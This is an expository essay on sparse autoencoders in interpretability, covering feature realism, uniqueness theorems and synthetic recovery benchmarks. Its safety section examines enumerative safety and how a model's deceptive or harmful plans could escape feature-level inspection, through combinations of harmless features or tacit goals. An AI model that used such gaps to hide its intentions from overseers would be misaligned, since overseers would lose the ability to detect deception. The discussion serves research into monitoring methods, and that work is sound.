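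Some units may have no meaning in terms of text. Smith's example is a loop counter, a variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a simple job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a variable like this, a researcher reading the passages where it was most active would probably not work out what it did, and it would get a poor automated interpretability score. Nobody has shown that such variables are common in language models. Smith argues only that it would be surprising if there were none, unless these models are limited to shallow computations.

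Even a feature with a seemingly clear meaning may not mean the same thing everywhere. Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use, and Smith similarly holds that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. While studying how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses, Smith found SAE features that seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural. The passages that activated these features most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a more specific meaning. Smith does not treat that meaning as the correct one, because the features still marked number in the circuit that handles relative clauses.

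A larger dictionary would not solve these problems. Smith compares cataloguing ever more features to Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, whose hero remembers everything and cannot form abstractions. Funes invents a system that gives every number its own name, and cannot understand the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary with nine coloured shapes in place of three colours and three shapes has the same defect, because it gives each combination its own entry.

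Smith's last argument comes from Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. Dennett attacked the assumption that a system must contain an explicit representation, such as a formula or a cell in a spreadsheet, of everything it knows. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but something must still use that picture to choose a move. If this always required another picture, the explanation would never end. At some point the player must be disposed to move knights correctly without looking up a rule. Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. A network could also have tacit knowledge spread over many circuits, in which case no feature would represent how knights move.

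The chess program AlphaZero is a clear example of tacit knowledge. If it prefers one move to another because a search through many lines of play gave a better average result, there may be no explicit reason for the choice anywhere in the system. But that search is part of the program around the neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find one inside a language model. The example therefore shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show how much of it language models have.

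In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have called the hypothesis wrong outright, because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. This argument works against anyone who treats a feature's label as an explanation. We can know that a model has an Arabic feature without knowing whether it recognises Arabic by the alphabet alone or also by the grammar.

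Realists can reply that features are the quantities a model computes with, and that the rules for computing them are in the weights and need no features of their own. The knight's position might then have a feature even though the rule for moving the knight does not. If this is right, the argument from tacit knowledge counts against the completeness of any list of features, but not against the reality of the features listed. Smith comes close to granting this in a review, calling a version of the hypothesis that makes no claim about what the directions mean "more defensible" while remaining sceptical of it.

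### Many ways to classify the same things

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about species. In *Disorder*, John Dupré (2025) argues that classification is always relative to a purpose. To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and moths. In Europe it usually comes from the genus *Cedrus*, but North America's eastern red cedar is a juniper and its western red cedar is a cypress. A botanist tracing descent has to separate trees that the carpenter has good reason to group together. Even biologists, according to Dupré, use more than two dozen concepts of species, based on ancestry, ecology, physiology and genetics, and there is no reason to think that any one of them will serve every legitimate purpose.

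Dupré calls this position promiscuous realism. It is realism because the kinds reflect properties that things actually have. The carpenter's cedar does resist rot, and a carpenter who included a wood that rots would be making a mistake. Dupré wrote in a 1993 book of "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world", a phrase Wilson (1996) quotes critically in *Promiscuous Realism*. In his reply to Wilson (1996), Dupré conceded that biologists might still converge on one conception of species, but held that the evidence is against it. Pluralism about neural networks is presumably open to evidence in the same way. It would be less plausible if methods with quite different aims and assumptions kept finding the same units.

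Other philosophers think some divisions are better than others regardless of anyone's purposes. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argued that only a small minority of properties, which he called natural, account for genuine similarity between things. Theodore Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), imagines a universe full of fluid that is red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants divide it along a different plane and name the resulting halves. They apply these words correctly and believe nothing false, but Sider holds that they are missing something because they have the wrong concepts.

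It isn't obvious how to apply this to a language model. Lewis's best examples of natural properties come from fundamental physics. The closest counterparts in a network seem to be its individual weights and neuron values, since every other quantity is a function of these and the input. But researchers gave up on individual neurons when they turned to SAEs. Defenders of privileged features therefore need units that are privileged at a higher level. Lewis allowed for degrees of naturalness, so the idea is coherent, but its defenders still have to explain what makes one higher-level division better than another.

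Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives such an account, which falls between the two sides. Dennett considers pictures in which random dots partly obscure a regular pattern. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the picture that uses it is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy. Two observers may find different patterns in the same picture, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with few. Both patterns can be real, and which to use depends on what the observer wants and how much error is tolerable. Two SAEs with different L0 values are related in much the same way. However, a pattern in a model's activations may be real in this sense without the model using it, so Dennett's test is easier to pass than the realist's test for a true feature.

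### What rules a dictionary out

Dupré's examples concern sorting many things into kinds, whereas an SAE divides one thing into parts. Williams and colleagues argue for pluralism about parts. Biologists explain living things at the level of ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and more than one of these levels has mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and, in another, a process to be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Researchers tend to treat feature splitting as a defect because they expect a unique decomposition. If there are several levels, a dictionary with one feature for punctuation and a dictionary with separate features for commas and full stops could both be right. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best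 choice to differ between, say, controlling a model's outputs and detecting deception.

This is a reasonable account of splitting, but it doesn't work for absorption. A feature that fires on words starting with S but not on "short" differs from a correct feature in accuracy, not in how finely it describes the model, so anyone who wants to know about first letters has reason to reject it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine pluralism about explanations with realism about what they explain. They argue that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. They also argue that no one can start without a theory. Using an SAE already assumes that features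 are sparse and linear, and choosing a TopK or JumpReLU SAE assumes that a feature with a small value is rarely important. But they require explanations to be faithful, meaning that the intermediate steps of the explanation must closely match the model's activations at each layer, so getting only the final output right is not enough.

The main objection to pluralism is that it seems to permit too much. If no decomposition of a network is privileged, any dictionary with readable labels should be as good as any other. Pluralists reply that a dictionary also has to predict what the model will do, support interventions that work, and describe the activations briefly, and that most dictionaries would fail. The reply is broadly right, but some of these requirements rule out more dictionaries than others.

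Suppose a model has one direction for Arabic script and another, at right angles to it, for computer code. Their values are a and c, and only a affects the probability of Arabic characters. A rival description uses the two directions halfway between the originals, turned by 45 degrees, with the values

s = (a + c)/√2 and t = (a − c)/√2

This is the network's version of Sider's badly divided fluid. The rival description loses no information, because a = (s + t)/√2 and c = (s − t)/√2, so anyone who can predict or change the output with a and c can also do so with s and t. The second pair is only more cumbersome, because ordinary Arabic text makes both s and t nonzero, and the rule for Arabic characters involves two quantities where one was enough. Prediction and intervention rule out dictionaries that lack the relevant information or combine it irreversibly. Choosing between dictionaries with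 the same information also requires a preference for simple descriptions.

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to make such preferences precise. They borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, an extra feature that adds 20 bits of complexity is worthwhile only if it makes the data more than 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. By this standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that many SAE explanations are ad hoc. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so their values are effectively free parameters, and researchers often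 enlarge a dictionary or allow more active features without clear justification. They think description length is a better measure of simplicity for SAEs than the number of active features.

A criterion like this would eliminate most readable dictionaries, but it could leave more than one. An explanation is a local maximum if no small change would improve it, and several very different explanations may meet that condition. The criterion also requires choosing a measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

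Pluralism also has a limit, since two explanations that contradict each other cannot both be correct. A carpenter's and a botanist's classifications can both be correct because they are compatible. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two groups of researchers analysed the same small task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, with contradictory mechanisms. At least one of those explanations must be wrong, and pluralism gives no reason to stop looking for the error.

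Realists could define the true features as those in a dictionary that passes every test of prediction, intervention and simplicity. If one dictionary did best for every purpose, little would be left of pluralism. But if several did equally well, or the best one changed with the purpose, "the true features" would not refer to any one set. The weekday circle from the previous section may be a small example of the best description changing with the purpose. Seven separate features are enough to record which day a text mentions, but the circle is better for explaining how the model adds two days to Monday.

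### Finding concepts nobody specified

In practice, pluralism means choosing a dictionary to suit the task. A researcher studying how a model treats women in general wants a feature for female words that is active on the names Lily and Sue, while someone tracking one character through a story wants a separate feature for Lily.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and less useful for acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if it turns out to be familiar.

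They developed this distinction to make sense of conflicting results. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform those that used the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. When Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested ways of detecting 500 concepts, four simpler methods did better than the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and further training also steered a model better than SAE features did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

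In all these tasks, the researcher names the concept at the start. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that an SAE can then offer little advantage. Its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and developers have already trained language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

In the successes they cite, the researchers start without a named concept. In one study, Rajiv Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes readers click on a headline. They trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe those features. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language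 model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had another success when they used a method closely related to the SAE to study how a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions supported this interpretation.

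An imperfect feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines for that subject and test the idea without the SAE. If absorption had caused the feature to miss some protest headlines, the labels would correct the error. If someone used the feature as a detector, the same gap would make it less accurate. Peng, Movva and colleagues do not treat the distinction as absolute, and they note that results with known concepts are improving.

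The headline study is evidence that SAE features are useful, but it provides little evidence about the natural divisions in a language model's computation, since its hypotheses were about headlines and readers. The couplet example does concern the model's computation, because the question was whether the model planned the rhyme. Answering it required a feature of the right breadth. Peng, Movva and colleagues observe that a feature active for all animals would have made it hard to tell whether the model was planning to use "rabbit". So a pragmatist may be free to choose the question, but the question then limits which dictionaries can be used to answer it. Smith's review reaches a similar practical conclusion, that SAEs are valuable as an approximation and an exploratory tool rather than as a way to find the model's "ground truth" variables.

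### Checking every feature for safety

Pluralism matters most for enumerative safety, as it is sometimes called, a proposal to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Smith traces it to research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. If the list were complete and every feature on it had a clear meaning, researchers could argue that a model with no feature for deceiving users, for example, is unable to deceive them.

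The length of the list is already a serious obstacle. Even the SAE with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet was far from complete, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that neurons can store an exponential number of features under the linear representation hypothesis. But a realist could hope to overcome this obstacle with better methods and more computing power.

Pluralists object, more basically, that "all the features" is not well defined, because a list can be complete only relative to some way of dividing the network. Suppose a model represents a harmful plan as a combination of individually harmless features. One dictionary might have a feature for the whole plan, and another might have only the parts. An inspector who checked every feature in the second dictionary would find nothing wrong, although it reconstructs the same activations. Checking combinations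 as well is hardly feasible, since 34 million features form about 580 trillion pairs.

A dictionary of features could also miss tacit knowledge. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without having any representation of that goal. If a language model could pursue a goal in the same way, through many separate habits, no dictionary of any size would have a feature for the goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which a model relies on but no person could understand. They offer no proof that such concepts are rare, and in their view the whole field depends on the conjecture that most of what matters in a model is understandable. Even if a dictionary had a feature for an alien concept, an inspector might be unable to tell whether it was dangerous.

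Researchers can still use SAEs to look for worrying representations. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Researchers can show that a model represents something worrying by finding one dictionary with a feature for it and confirming by intervention that the model uses that feature. Showing that the model represents nothing worrying would require the strong feature hypothesis, or something close to it, to be true.

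## When sparse reconstruction recovers the features that generated the data

Researchers often take low reconstruction error as a sign that an SAE has found real features. An SAE can use only a few directions for each activation, so wrong directions should reconstruct it poorly. Researchers can test this on artificial activations, whose true features they know.

Good reconstruction is evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features only if three conditions hold, and each condition needs its own evidence. The data must have only one sparse description, since otherwise a different dictionary could reconstruct the data equally well. The true features must also give the lowest loss, and training must find them.

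### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary D and want to find the code f for an activation x = Df. If the dictionary has more directions than x has entries, infinitely many codes solve the equation. In their review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad examine when the sparsest solution is unique and when an efficient method can find it.

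Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero). Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active features, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values, and the directions weighted by those values would add up to zero. This is impossible if 2k is smaller than the spark, so an activation can have at most one code whose number of active features is less than half the spark.

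The spark of a large dictionary is usually too hard to compute. A cruder measure is the mutual coherence μ, the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions. A code with k active features is certain to be the sparsest if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Conditions of this kind also guarantee that practical algorithms can find the code. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives one under which both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit succeed. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one direction at a time, while basis pursuit minimises the sum of the absolute values in the code.

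An SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) showed that the data can determine both, except for the order and scale of the features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k of m directions and that any 2k directions are linearly independent. Under these assumptions, k + 1 random activations from each possible set of k features are enough to determine the dictionary and codes with probability one.

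The case k = 2 shows why. All activations that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and three activations are unlikely to lie in the same plane by chance. A counting argument shows that any other dictionary with two active features per activation must also have two directions in that plane. The same is true of the plane for features 1 and 3. The two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1, so the other dictionary must contain that direction too. The argument works only if every pair of features occurs. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, only 9 of the 15 possible pairs occur, so the theorem doesn't apply.

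Hillar and Sommer conclude that, under their conditions, any sparse method that reconstructs the data exactly has recovered the original features. This is the best mathematical support for treating reconstruction as evidence that the features are real. However, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to a third of the variation unexplained. Hillar and Sommer cite experiments in which recovery worked despite measurement errors, but they don't establish when training converges.

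A dictionary's appearance can be misleading. One trained on compressed photographs looked like random noise, yet its codes tracked the same edge-like patterns that a dictionary learns from full photographs.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. This ratio of 32 features per dimension is closer to that of SAEs trained on language models than the ratio of about two that was typical of earlier tests. In the paper's simpler setting, every feature was active equally often and independently of the others, with 20 active on average and strengths mostly near 1. The researchers also gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0.

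In 100 dimensions, any 100 random directions are linearly independent with probability one, and any 101 are dependent. The spark is therefore 101, so every true code in this test with up to 50 active features is unique. Only a few activations in a billion would have more than 50 active features.

The coherence guarantee covers almost none of these codes. Among the 5.1 million pairs of directions, the closest pair should have a cosine similarity of about 0.49. The guarantee then holds only for k below 1.52, which means activations with a single active feature. Even with the 3,200 directions spread as evenly as possible, some pair would have a similarity of at least 0.098, which would raise the limit to at most five active features.

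For random dictionaries, Hillar and Sommer quote a less strict condition from the theory of compressed sensing. The codes can be recovered efficiently when the number of dimensions is at least C·k·log(m/k), where C is a constant. Here k·ln(m/k) is 101.5 and the number of dimensions is 100, so whether the condition holds depends on C. The theorem about dictionaries is no more help in practice, because the number of samples it gives as sufficient is about 10⁵³, which is 21 times the number of possible sets of 20 features. Experiments suggest that much less data is often enough.

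Uniqueness is also easily lost when the reconstruction is only approximate. We can roughly count the alternatives by treating the wrong directions as random. Several hundred entirely wrong sets of 20 directions from the same dictionary would rebuild a typical activation with a squared error below 5%, and about 10³⁴ would rebuild it with a squared error below a third.

### What the SAEs recovered

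Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, while explaining 67–73% of the variance.

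An explained variance of 0.67 in this test is close to what one can get without learning anything. One could draw 3,200 new random directions, unrelated to the true ones, and approximate each activation using the 20 that point most nearly along it, weighting each by the activation's projection onto it and rescaling the sum to fit. A rough calculation puts the explained variance of this method at 0.63. It does this well because, with 32 directions for every dimension, some always lie near the activation by chance.

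In a second setting, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, closer to the long-tailed frequencies researchers see in practice. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages weight every feature equally, whether it is active once in 16 inputs or once in 300,000. If the recovered features are the most frequent ones, then 7–9% of the features account for 50–59% of all feature activations, and 43% account for nearly 99%. By that measure TopK did very well, but it still missed more than half of the features, which would matter to someone who wanted to check every feature for safety.

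Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits how many features can be active on each input, which allows fewer alternative descriptions. But they call its success an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with random components scored about as well as fully trained ones on a real language model. This is weak evidence against TopK, since the same paper argues that those scores cannot be used to tell whether an SAE has found true features.

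TopK also did better on more realistic artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a large benchmark whose known features are correlated and form hierarchies. They describe it as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest SAE feature, averaged over the true features.

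| SAE | Features allowed per input | Explained variance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues rightly present these results as further evidence that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 features per input reconstructs about as well as a TopK SAE with 20, but its features are much further from the true ones. However, among SAEs with the same number of features per input, ranking by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking by recovery. Only BatchTopK and JumpReLU at 100 swap places, and they are nearly tied on both measures. Reconstruction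 may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between similar SAEs, though no particular score is enough to establish that the features are true. It is not reliable when L0 is too low, as the experiments on L0 showed.

### Whether the true features give the lowest loss

The failures may occur because the loss is lower for something other than the true features, as with coloured shapes and absorption. Those examples depend on features occurring only in certain combinations, whereas the features in the simpler test were independent.

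Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary limit how similar the directions of two features can be. Suppose feature B has an average value of 0.5 and is sometimes inactive, but its lowest value while feature A is inactive is 0.3. Relative to B's average, that lowest value is (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4. The two features can then belong to an optimal dictionary only if the cosine similarity of their directions is at most 0.4. If it is higher, a small change to the codes lowers the loss. If A and B are sometimes inactive together, the relative lowest value is −1, so the limit rises to 1 and any similarity is allowed.

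Independent sparse features are often inactive together, so they meet the condition in Dorrell's analysis. The analysis therefore gives no reason to think that the loss ruled out the true dictionary in the test with 3,200 features. But meeting the condition does not prove that the true dictionary was best under that loss, and the analysis leaves out the encoder.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, include the encoder in their analysis of a simplified SAE, which uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no bias or sparsity penalty. They prove that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error when the overlapping directions form regular shapes such as polygons. Even so, the SAE can return the wrong feature values.

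In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE has the correct directions but returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which they call feature vanishing. This error has two causes. First, the three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore describe it equally well, and no method could tell from the activation which set is true. Second, an ideal sparse coder would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so only the remaining error, from there to 0.3, 0 and 0, comes from the encoder.

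Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when features are extremely sparse. The SAE then recovers the true values, and if it has exactly the right number of features, the true dictionary is the only optimum. But the proof relies on inputs hardly ever having more than one active feature. In the test with 3,200 features, inputs had an average of 20 active features, even though each feature was active less than 1% of the time.

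### Whether training finds them

Even if the true features had the lowest loss, training could stop at a worse dictionary. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that one training method reaches the true features. Every SAE feature has a bias that determines how easily it becomes active. Most methods train the biases to reduce the loss, but Chen and colleagues' method adjusts them during training so that features are active at a chosen frequency. In the practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, different groups of features have different target frequencies.

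The proof covers a simplified version of the method. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of true features with nonnegative values and that they meet further statistical conditions. For data that already have this structure, the proof shows that training recovers every true feature, which is stronger than showing that the true features would be optimal. Chen and colleagues then applied Group Bias Adaptation to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba, and reported that it matched the best existing balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

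The method needs suitable target frequencies, although Lamsiyah and colleagues describe it as needing no tuning. They report that it recovered all 128 features in an artificial data set when its targets covered the true range of frequencies, but five (3.9%) when they did not. Anyone who applies the method to a language model has to guess that range.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation individually, often over many steps. An SAE's encoder instead computes each code in a single pass. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation.

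*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual encoder, which has one linear step and one nonlinear step, cannot always recover the true sparse code, even when that code is unique and a search could find it.

The test with 3,200 features illustrates how large the gap can be. Suppose an encoder has all the true directions and measures how far an activation extends along each. If 20 features are active with strength 1, interference from the other 19 shifts each active feature's reading by about 0.44 in either direction. The 3,180 inactive features should read 0, but interference shifts their readings by a similar amount, pushing about 40 of them above 1. An encoder that keeps the 20 highest readings would select roughly 7 active features and 13 inactive ones. No other linear reading would do much better, because the activations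 are spread almost evenly over all directions.

With this encoder, the true dictionary would explain roughly 0.7 of the variance, compared with 0.63 for random directions. Finding the true features would therefore reduce the loss only slightly more than using random directions, which may be why three of the four designs did not find them. The small difference was evidently enough for TopK, but its 99.9% recovery measures only directions and does not show that its features were active on the right inputs.

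*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that, on artificial data, SAEs recovered the true values less well than sparse coding did, even with enough dimensions for the theory to guarantee exact recovery. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an iterative search algorithm, while keeping its trained dictionary, did not close the gap. The same algorithm did much better when it learned its own dictionary, and the paper concludes that the SAE's learned dictionary is the bottleneck. A likely explanation is that training had fitted the dictionary to the SAE's limited encoder, and replacing the encoder afterward did not change the dictionary.

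Using a better encoder from the start can improve reconstruction without recovering the true features. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder did this by exploiting chance overlaps between directions. A more thorough search can find more of the wrong sets of directions that happen to fit, so better reconstruction is weaker evidence of true features when the encoder is more powerful. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that getting closer to the ideal sparse code helps only if that code contains the features one is looking for.

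### Whether the shortest description follows the structure

Defenders of reconstruction could reply that sparsity is a poor measure of simplicity, and that a better one would lead to the true features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who has the dictionary. For an SAE with D features it is at most about

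L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for each feature value and log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is active. Making the dictionary larger and the code sparser reduces the first factor but raises the second, so the shortest description is often somewhere in between.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives only about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but it is the only one that loses information, explaining 93% of the variance.

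The comparison leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that these become negligible with enough data, which is true for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data. If a dictionary had one feature for each of a billion training activations, identifying the right feature would take only 30 bits, and the formula would score this useless dictionary better than any real SAE.

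A more interesting test is whether minimizing description length avoids unwanted combinations of features. Suppose the true features A and B are each active on 20% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each, or three features that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The three-feature dictionary always has a lower L0. The table compares the two dictionaries' description lengths, using the formula for on-or-off features from Ayonrinde and colleagues' paper.

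| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of inputs (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 15% of inputs (correlated) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

When A and B are independent, the true features give the shorter description, although the combination is sparser. When they are strongly correlated, the combination is sparser and also gives the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat description length as a sensible rule for deciding when a feature should split. But the true features differ between the two rows only in how often they occur together.

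The preference comes from describing each feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require because people need to understand features one at a time. If the sender could use the correlation between features, both dictionaries would need 1.15 bits in the correlated case, since they contain the same information. Description length measured this way therefore favours statistically independent features, and true features may not be independent. It also fails on the coloured shapes, where six separate features for colours and shapes need 5.51 bits per input and nine combined features need 4.53, because the three colours exclude one another and so are not independent.

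Minimizing description length handles hierarchies better than a sparsity penalty does, provided the SAE's design allows for them. Suppose "animal" is active on 20% of inputs and "bird" on 5%. A conventional SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which together take 0.896 bits to send. Sending "animal" first, and then "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.884 bits. The saving is small, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical description is always shorter. A sparsity penalty instead favors "bird" and "animal other than a bird", as in feature splitting.

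There is some experimental support as well. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic on artificial data, in which a related measure of information changed direction at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features. They found a similar pattern themselves when they trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The narrowest dictionaries contained small fragments or blurred patterns, and the widest contained almost complete digits. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. People write digits in strokes, so the shortest description seems to have come close to how the data arose, although the researchers judged the match by eye.

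## Whether the same features return with a new size, seed or data set

If a feature is a unit the model already has, it should also appear in another SAE trained with a different seed or a larger dictionary. A feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run, and an explanation that relies on it will be hard to replicate.

An artefact of the loss, such as a "blue square" feature, can recur too. Features can also match because the SAEs shared details of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind trained every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial weights. They suspect this is why another group found matching features in SAEs for neighbouring layers.

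SAEs can recover true features and still agree poorly between runs. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data made from 80 true ones. The true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their best matches in the SAE, but pairing all 160 features from one run with those from another gave an average of only 0.77. The SAEs had twice as many features as necessary, and different runs used the spare ones differently.

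### Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. To test whether a larger SAE contains new information or only divides the old information more finely, they copied features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. The error falls if the smaller SAE was missing the information in a feature, and rises if the smaller SAE already covered it, because the same content is then added twice.

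In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, Bussmann and Leask give the counts for the two smallest SAEs. They sorted the larger SAE's 1,536 features by their highest cosine similarity to any of the smaller SAE's 768 features, then added them to the smaller SAE one at a time.

| Highest similarity | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel" features) | 628 | 29 |
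| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction" features) | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature in the larger SAE was active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar feature in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%.

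Most reconstruction features make reconstruction worse when added to the smaller SAE, but they can replace the similar features already there, which usually lowers L0. Leask and colleagues moved in steps from the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping in the reconstruction features. Reconstruction improved on average at every step.

Realists would expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, but it is harder for them to explain why some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in a smaller one. If a broad feature had simply split, each resulting feature should resemble only that one. A feature that resembles two or more looks like a combination of them, as a "blue square" feature would. This evidence depends on a threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask call "somewhat arbitrary" and which correctly predicts the effect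 on the error for 80% of the features in the table.

Some changes with size are harmless. Bussmann and Leask also found that a single weekday feature in the smallest SAE split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152 features. The broad feature's direction was close to the average of the narrow ones. The conjecture that true features come in clusters predicts this, but so does the pluralist view that both levels of detail are legitimate.

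### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations more systematically by training a meta-SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance among the directions. The parts of the Einstein feature included astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, as well as science, Germany and fame. The parts of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

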